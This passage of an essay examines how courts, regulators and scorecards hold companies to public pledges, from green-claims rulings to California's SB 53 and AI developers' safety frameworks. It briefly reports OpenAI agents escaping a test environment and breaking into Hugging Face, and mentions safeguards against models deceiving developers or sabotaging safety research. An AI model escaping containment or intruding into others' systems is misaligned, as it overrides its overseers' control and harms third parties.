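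Public emissions figures are not enough to hold companies to their pledges. Outsiders could look up the emissions of 33/50 participants and Climate Challenge utilities, but few seem to have done so, and the Department of Energy did not penalize utilities that missed their commitments. Governments can also offer rewards. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) give the example of Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which a company with a certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. Such a reward makes signing more attractive to good and bad companies alike, so the certificate must be hard for bad companies to get.

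The cost of keeping a promise may matter as much as enforcement. Companies did well on accidents and eggs, where keeping the promise was cheap or partly paid for itself, and worse on pollution, where it was expensive and recovered none of its cost. A campaign as persistent as the one on eggs might have failed if it had asked companies to double their costs. No study has tested the two explanations separately, because no one has assigned codes to companies at random.

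As with the banks in poorer countries, signing can identify cleaner companies even if it does not make them cleaner. An investor choosing between two utilities in 1995 could have used early membership of Climate Challenge as a sign of lower emissions later. Before 2002, Responsible Care membership did not identify cleaner companies, because members tended to have dirtier plants.

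## Courts and regulators that hold companies to their words

Expulsion is about the worst a trade association can do to a member, but a court can make a company pay damages, withdraw an advertisement or hand over its files. Courts enforce a public promise only if someone with a right to sue can bring it under a branch of law, and each branch requires different proof.

| Route | What the claimant must usually show | Who can usually sue |
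|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company made the claimant a definite promise in exchange for something | The other party |
| Consumer deception | The statement was likely to mislead ordinary customers | Regulators, and in some places customers or campaign groups |
| Securities fraud | The company misstated a fact that mattered to investors, knowingly or recklessly | Investors and financial regulators |
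| Charity law | Managers used assets given for one purpose for another | State attorneys general, sometimes donors |
| Company law | The directors broke their duties to the company | Shareholders |
| A law on published policies | The company did not follow its own policy | A regulator that the law names |

### Promises that become contracts

In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in London that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it for nearly two months, caught influenza and asked for the money. The company replied that no sensible person would take the advertisement seriously. In 1892 the Court of Appeal ruled that the company had to pay, partly because it had also advertised that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

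Few corporate pledges are like this, because they rarely require the reader to do anything in return. Walmart's code for its suppliers set labour standards and gave Walmart the right to inspect factories. Workers in several countries sued, arguing that the code was also a promise to them. In 2009 a US appeals court rejected that argument because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect but had not promised the workers that it would.

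Companies can choose to make a pledge legally binding by writing it as a contract. Contract law works well for enforcing these pledges, but very seldom for enforcing others. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed an agreement with trade unions on factory inspections and repairs. Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions did so against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

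### Deception, and the rule on puffery

Under deception law, it is easier to hold a company liable for a false statement about the present than for a broken promise. Breaking a promise doesn't make it a lie, so in a fraud case the claimant usually has to prove that the company never meant to keep it. Outsiders rarely have that evidence. The US government won its 2006 ruling against tobacco companies with the help of decades of their internal documents.

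Consumer regulators have an easier task, because they usually need to show only that a practice was likely to mislead. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated Facebook's breaches of its privacy promises to users as deception, and Facebook accepted a formal order in 2012 without paying a fine. The order allowed the FTC to seek fines for later violations, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it.

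Much corporate language escapes both kinds of claim as "puffery", which in American law means a statement so vague or plainly promotional that no reasonable person would rely on it. The rule stops people from suing over every boast, but it also protects a company that calls safety its highest priority and neglects it. A rival that promises to inspect every mine once a week has made a statement lawyers can check. If both statements earn the same praise, the careless company does better to stay vague, and so does a careful one that fears an honest mistake.

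Shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna over its statements about its commitment to legal compliance after regulators found serious failures, and in 2019 an appeals court dismissed the statements as puffery. Shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy did better. Massey had told investors that it put safety first, but it had also published accident rates. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 men in 2010, a judge let the shareholders' case proceed, and the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million.

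Since 1995, US law has also shielded companies from private securities suits over pledges about the distant future and other forward-looking statements, when the statements carry meaningful warnings. This is one reason companies publish legal notices like Shell's. Investors who sue therefore usually have to find a false statement about something that had already happened.

It can be hard to prove that a company misled investors, even when the law does not require proof of intent. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under such a law, accusing it of misleading investors about how it allowed for future climate rules in its planning. In 2019, after a trial, the judge ruled for the company, finding no proof that it had misled a reasonable investor. In American securities class actions overall, judges have dismissed a little under half of the cases, and nearly all the rest have settled.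 Nobody seems to have published separate figures for cases about pledges, which are probably dismissed more often.

*Kasky v. Nike* tested whether a company can be liable for what it says to defend its reputation outside ordinary advertisements. Nike had answered criticism of its Asian suppliers in press releases and letters to universities, stating among other things that workers earned about double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where free-speech law gives speakers wide protection even for mistakes.

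In 2002 California's supreme court ruled against Nike by four votes to three. It treated Nike's statements about working conditions as commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own business to likely customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and Nike settled by giving $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group. No court decided whether the statements were false. The ruling applies more clearly to factual claims about working conditions than to promises to improve them.

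### European judgments on green claims

European courts have been less tolerant of vagueness. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court found that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the airline KLM were misleading. Some were too general for customers to know what benefit KLM meant. Others exaggerated the benefits of tree planting and alternative fuels, which only slightly reduce the harm from flying. The court held that a company must be honest and concrete when it tells customers about its climate ambitions. But it did not order a correction, because KLM had already stopped using the claims, and KLM could keep advertising flights.

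A Paris court ruled more directly on a pledge in October 2025. TotalEnergies had told customers that it aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 "together with society" and wanted to be a major player in the energy transition. The court found this misleading because customers would think the plan matched the scientific path to the Paris Agreement's goals, while the company was still expanding oil and gas. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements within a month or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, and to publish the ruling on its website. The court rejected complaints about the promotion of gas and biofuels.

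The court based its judgment on what TotalEnergies was doing at the time, so the campaigners did not have to wait until 2050 for a ruling. But the court awarded the three campaign groups only €8,000 each, and the company could comply by changing its website without changing its investments.

Joana Setzer and Catherine Higham of the London School of Economics counted about 140 "climate-washing" cases, which challenge misleading climate claims, worldwide up to 2023. Claimants had won over 70% of those that had finished. Campaigners pick strong cases, so a company's typical green claim would be less likely to lose in court than that figure suggests.

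The European Union has since written a similar standard into consumer law. From 27 September 2026, a company may not advertise its future environmental performance to consumers unless it has published a detailed and realistic plan with measurable, dated targets, and an independent expert regularly checks its progress. The rules do not require the company to meet those targets.

### Whether a court can order a future cut

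The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie argued that Shell's business plans broke the general duty of care in Dutch law, which forbids careless harm to others. In 2021 a court in The Hague agreed and ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included emissions from customers' use of Shell's products, though Shell only had to make its best efforts to cut those.

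In November 2024 an appeals court overturned the order. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but it found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single oil and gas company must cut its emissions. It also doubted that an order on customers' emissions would help, because other companies could sell more fuel if Shell sold less.

Shell had promised to halve the emissions from its operations by 2030 from their 2016 level, and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. The court therefore saw no sign that Shell was about to break its duty on these emissions. A target can protect a company from a court order, which gives an insincere company another reason to announce one. It also gives Shell a reason to keep this target, because it would lose that defence by dropping it. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

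Shareholders have had less success forcing companies to change their plans. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that owned 27 Shell shares, tried to sue the company's directors in London over their climate strategy. In 2023 the High Court refused permission, leaving it to the directors to weigh climate risk against other business concerns.

### Promises made at a company's founding

Charity law can make a promise binding even if nobody could enforce it as a contract, because people who accept money for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed that purpose by building a for-profit business.

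Musk asked the court to return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit, remove chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. Defence lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that his donations came without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had missed the three-year time limit, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge agreed. Musk had argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft removed the caps on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI answered that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had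 broken its founding promises.

*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second trial phase on competition claims. The appeal will be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for long-term pledges. When a company retreats in small steps, it is hard to say when it broke its word. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the non-profit was still in charge and investors' profits were still capped.

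Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions without a trial. These included continued control by the non-profit and a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. Because OpenAI wanted their consent, the attorneys general had much more leverage than a donor who sues afterward.

### California's law on AI safety frameworks

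A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own policy. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large AI developers must publish a safety framework, and a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law). Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the framework.

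*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the bargain behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

The penalty is small. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. In the theory section's worked example, keeping the pledge cost even the careful company $4 million, so it would break its word if it faced only a $1 million fine for a single violation, even if detection were certain. A company could commit several violations at once, and a public finding against it might hurt it more than the fine, but the fine alone would deter little. Anthropic's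 revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so the maximum penalty equalled less than half an hour of sales.

A company may also change its framework. According to the National Law Review, the company must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but the company can still openly lower its standard and comply with the lower one.

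The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

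Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company held that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with an ability to work independently for long periods, a position it had explained in the safety report released with the model.

Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case, points out that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure this kind of independence. Under the company's reading, it could therefore delay a safeguard indefinitely, pending a test that does not exist. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, also concluded that the original wording was clear.

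OpenAI can reasonably point to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and applied the rating as a precaution. Penalising OpenAI would add to the incentive Anthropic described to avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached.

To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had misread its own safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody has tested whether they would do the same with a safety framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026), and California has announced no penalty under the law.

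In a more serious event in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the intrusion met the threshold for mandatory incident reports. The amendments that reduced the penalty had also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

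Elsewhere, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general relied on older laws, writing to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not accuse it of breaking a particular pledge, but they told it to preserve its records, including all those about its policies for testing models safely and any internal complaints. If a lawsuit follows, those records could reveal more about OpenAI's safety promises than its published reports do.

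Private groups are suing AI companies under California's unfair-competition law, the one Kasky used against Nike. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

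The non-profits must first show that they have the right to sue. Since voters narrowed the law in 2004, private claimants must have lost money or property. But the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it spent responding to the conduct as such a loss. The leaders' warnings may help to prove danger, but they don't amount to a promise to stop.

In November 2026 a state report recommended replacing much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own rules with state minimum standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under such a law, a company could no longer reduce its duties by rewriting its framework, though lawmakers would have to keep the standards up to date.

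### Saying less, or rewriting early

In response to the 2002 ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and did not resume publishing until 2005. Keeping quiet about environmental plans to avoid criticism or lawsuits is now called "greenhushing". In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed 1,200 companies with net-zero commitments, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them.

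Canada is a clearer example because the silence followed a change in the law so closely. In June 2024 the country began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business with evidence from a recognised method, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had advertised its net zero plans, soon removed everything from its website. In November 2025 the government proposed withdrawing parts of the rule, arguing that it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental work.

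How much the public loses depends on what the companies stop saying. It lost little when KLM withdrew its slogans, but when a company hides a target with a figure and a date, journalists and investors can no longer check it. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of statement has gone, since a company may go silent either because it has no plan or because its lawyers are cautious. Requiring companies to disclose their targets would avoid part of this problem.

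Other companies keep making pledges but change what they promise. In August 2024 the appeals court in Washington, DC, let the environmental group Earth Island Institute sue Coca-Cola over its sustainability claims, rejecting the argument that aspirational statements can't mislead consumers. One of those claims was a goal of helping to collect a bottle or can for every one the company sold by 2030. That December, Coca-Cola replaced it with a goal of 70–75% by 2035. The company did not attribute the change to the lawsuit, and the old goal may have been out of reach.

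Anthropic's change came even closer to when its promises would have gained legal force. The company had endorsed SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Gallagher reports, it published a separate compliance framework that set out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Williams and Freund also note that this document exists to meet the company's statutory duties. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was therefore in its voluntary policy, not in the compliance framework.

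A company has a legitimate reason to keep two documents, because it can then promise more than the law requires without risking a fine for each ambitious goal it misses. But a reader who knows that California enforces safety frameworks may wrongly assume that it enforces all of a company's safety promises.

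## AI companies' pledges and what became of them

AI companies began making public safety promises before any law required them to, and few of those promises have come before a court. Instead, researchers and campaigners have judged the promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They made promises including to have testers probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies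 kept them.

### What the scorecards measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, at the end of 2024.

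The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where together they earned eight of a possible 48 points (17%) across three questions. All eight points went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These scores measure openness more than conduct. Wang and colleagues left out press reports, leaks and outside tests, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but writes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them unguarded. Companies also have more reason to keep quiet about security than about the other subjects. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise about weights barely applied to them. Still, every company could have raised its score by publishing more, and eleven disclosed nothing about weight security after promising the White House they would take care of it.

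The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Early signatories generally scored better than late ones, and early joiners of the Climate Challenge agreement also did better than late ones. But the first companies to sign the White House commitments were mostly the largest AI developers, which have the most staff to write documents. Wang and colleagues also had no group of non-signatories, so they could not tell whether signing changed what companies did. They recommend that signatories publish a report within six months explaining which of their actions resulted from the promise.

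A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. By early 2026 Anthropic and 11 other companies had published frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

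The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, set up a public tracker that grades the signatories' policies against the text they signed. It also drew attention to a smaller lapse by Elon Musk's company xAI, which published only a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised one within three months, and missed that deadline. xAI then published the revised framework in August.

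The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge, but 16 months after its deadline the institute was still urging each to publish a full framework.

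The reviewers used press reports as well as company documents, so their grades reflect conduct better than Wang and colleagues' scores do. But the grades also reflect the institute's views. It campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and several of the reviewers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have warned publicly of catastrophe. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company can therefore lose marks by disagreeing with the institute. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights and let customers build in their own safety controls.

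The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so small differences between companies mean little. Anthropic averaged 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, but OpenAI would have come first if three of the seven reviewers had marked Anthropic one full grade lower throughout. Mistral averaged 0.33, which is much too far below Anthropic to explain that way.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. This finding depends less on the institute's outlook than its others do, because anyone can compare the texts of the pledges.

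### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Few safety pledges by AI companies have been as specific, but OpenAI did not state how it would count the 20%, when the team would get it, or how outsiders would know whether it had.

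Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike described the same shortage under his own name.

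That July a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made a year earlier, but that one was for research that might earn nothing for decades. "Safety efforts" can include filtering abuse and testing products before launch, which a company selling a chatbot to millions of people has to do anyway.

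The pledge as originally worded would have become easier to keep if OpenAI had waited. Suppose the company had 100 chips in July 2023 and owed the team 20 of them. If its stock tripled every year, it would have had 2,700 chips three years later, and the 20 would have been less than 1% of them. The pledge was hard to keep only in the first year or so, when chips were scarce and ChatGPT's customers were using them, and the team reported being refused chips during that period.

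OpenAI ranked first in Wang and colleagues' table for the same period. Its promise of computing power was not among the White House commitments, so it did not affect the score.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest AI pledge to follow over time, because the company publishes a list of changes with each version. The 2023 version based its promise to pause on numbered AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous.

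The first version had a narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote as covering an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

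The wider clause had the same weakness as Shell's clause about a world that is not net zero. If rivals carried on without precautions, it released Anthropic from its promise to pause, even though that is when keeping such a promise is expensive.

The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes many smaller revisions, in both directions.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or tightened |
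|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Widened the escape clause, and allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of tests | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one | A threshold for helping states' weapons programmes |
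| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing it considered significant | A statement that it might pause in further cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | A right for its trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
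| 3.3, May 2026 | Raised the level of skill a model needs to reach the higher biological weapons threshold | Lowered the scale of disaster that the threshold covers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Gave complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance | A duty to disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Companies mostly loosened duties to stop work or meet a standard, and mostly added duties to write something or show it to someone. Both kinds of duty matter for safety, but in a race a report sets a developer back much less than a pause.

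In version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its level 3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that only a few employees could steal one. That may be right, but a company that had found the standard too hard to meet in time could have given the same explanation.

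The old policy did change what Anthropic did. The company applied the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards included filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy forced it to do work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. This fits the argument for aspirational talk better than anything in the European banks' record.

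### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to work towards this standard but does not commit to meeting it. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish Risk Reports that an outsider reviews.

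Anthropic's public goals fall between cheap talk and hard commitments. The company says they are not hard commitments, but it undertakes to grade itself against them and to avoid lowering one merely because it could not reach it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October. The company judged the result itself, but it had published the goal, the comparison and the deadline beforehand and had admitted to only moderate confidence of success, which is more than most companies with 2020 emissions targets offered.

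Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic would then match those safeguards before continuing. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not a delay.

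The two promises to delay will rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That makes a clear lead unlikely. The second promise applies only if even the least careful competitor has adequate safeguards. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence of those safeguards from companies that publish little.

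### Whether a lone pause would make sense

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. It wrote that if one pauses and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to research safety and influence policy. According to Semafor, one board member compared the old rule to being tied to a mast. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

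The problem is real and resembles the joint project in the theory section. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals and made the promise anyway. In 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to decide whether to keep it.

Any developer can also make this argument, since each can believe that it is more careful than the company that would overtake it. In April 2025, OpenAI had already adopted a clause that let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that recent calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for the option to pause depend on several companies in several countries stopping together, and that no company has promised to stop first. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

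Williams and Freund had mixed views of the change. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, while defending the model's release anyway, will not have the same effect.

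Williams and Freund became more positive after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission to either, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They still wanted more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation.

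*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's CEO, proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident outside evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve AI. Lobbying for a law can be a costly signal if a careless company would lose too much under the law to support it. But Anthropic already does much of what Amodei proposes, so the law would probably burden its rivals more than Anthropic, and a company that cared only about beating its rivals could support it too.

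### The threshold that Anthropic met

In version 3.4, Anthropic counts its AI-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over a long period before AI helped much. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a large part of the speedup.

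The second comparison makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a standard measure of progress used to rise ninefold each year, but would now rise only threefold without AI because chips have become harder to get. If AI keeps it rising ninefold, AI has doubled the rate, since tripling twice is a ninefold rise. But progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and a constant rate gives little reason to expect that. AI could therefore account for half of progress without meeting the threshold.

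METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about this threshold twice. The first review followed the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research dangerously. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the evidence did not adequately support the argument.

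In August 2026 Anthropic published a second report, which included a review by its model, Claude, of one of the company's risk assessments. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

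In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold.

The same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to the company's data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other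 developers go faster, which is a sensible reason both for a company worried about a race and for one that wants to win it.

Whether METR counts as outside verification depends on the terms of each review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. By November METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered. Anthropic still chose the reviewer, but METR has publicly contradicted the company twice on a question that could embarrass it, something the tobacco industry's research council hardly ever did. Anthropic's trust could also have requested a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic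 Risk Report* that it had not.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published the day before had judged that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the company's research as a whole.

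Once the threshold was met, Anthropic had to carry out the plans it had listed for that point and have an outsider review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold. It did not have to pause. It is unclear whether any existing model is above the threshold, since the company based its declaration on future models.

Supporters of the February rewrite can cite the declaration as evidence that the change worked. Anthropic had argued that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that it had reached a threshold, and nine months after removing the main penalty it admitted reaching one, even though its current models had not clearly done so. But METR's review had just made denial harder, and a company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors. Investors may also have welcomed the news that Anthropic expected AI to double the speed of its research, so a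 declaration that would once have been costly may now help to promote the company.

### Acts that cost something

Signing the White House and Seoul commitments required little of AI companies, so acts that require sacrifice should be better evidence of what they intend. The test of each act is whether a company with no special concern for safety would have done the same.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. It later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research and wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained one of the fastest-growing audiences in the history of software. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, and Claude has never had as many users as ChatGPT.

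Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much it would give up by delaying the release of its chatbot. Few people expected a chatbot to be so popular, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview. The strength of a signal depends on the cost the sender expected. A young company with few staff and limited computing power might also have waited anyway, and the public learned of the decision only afterwards, from the company. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic's founders worried about a race, but much weaker evidence than its cost in hindsight suggests.

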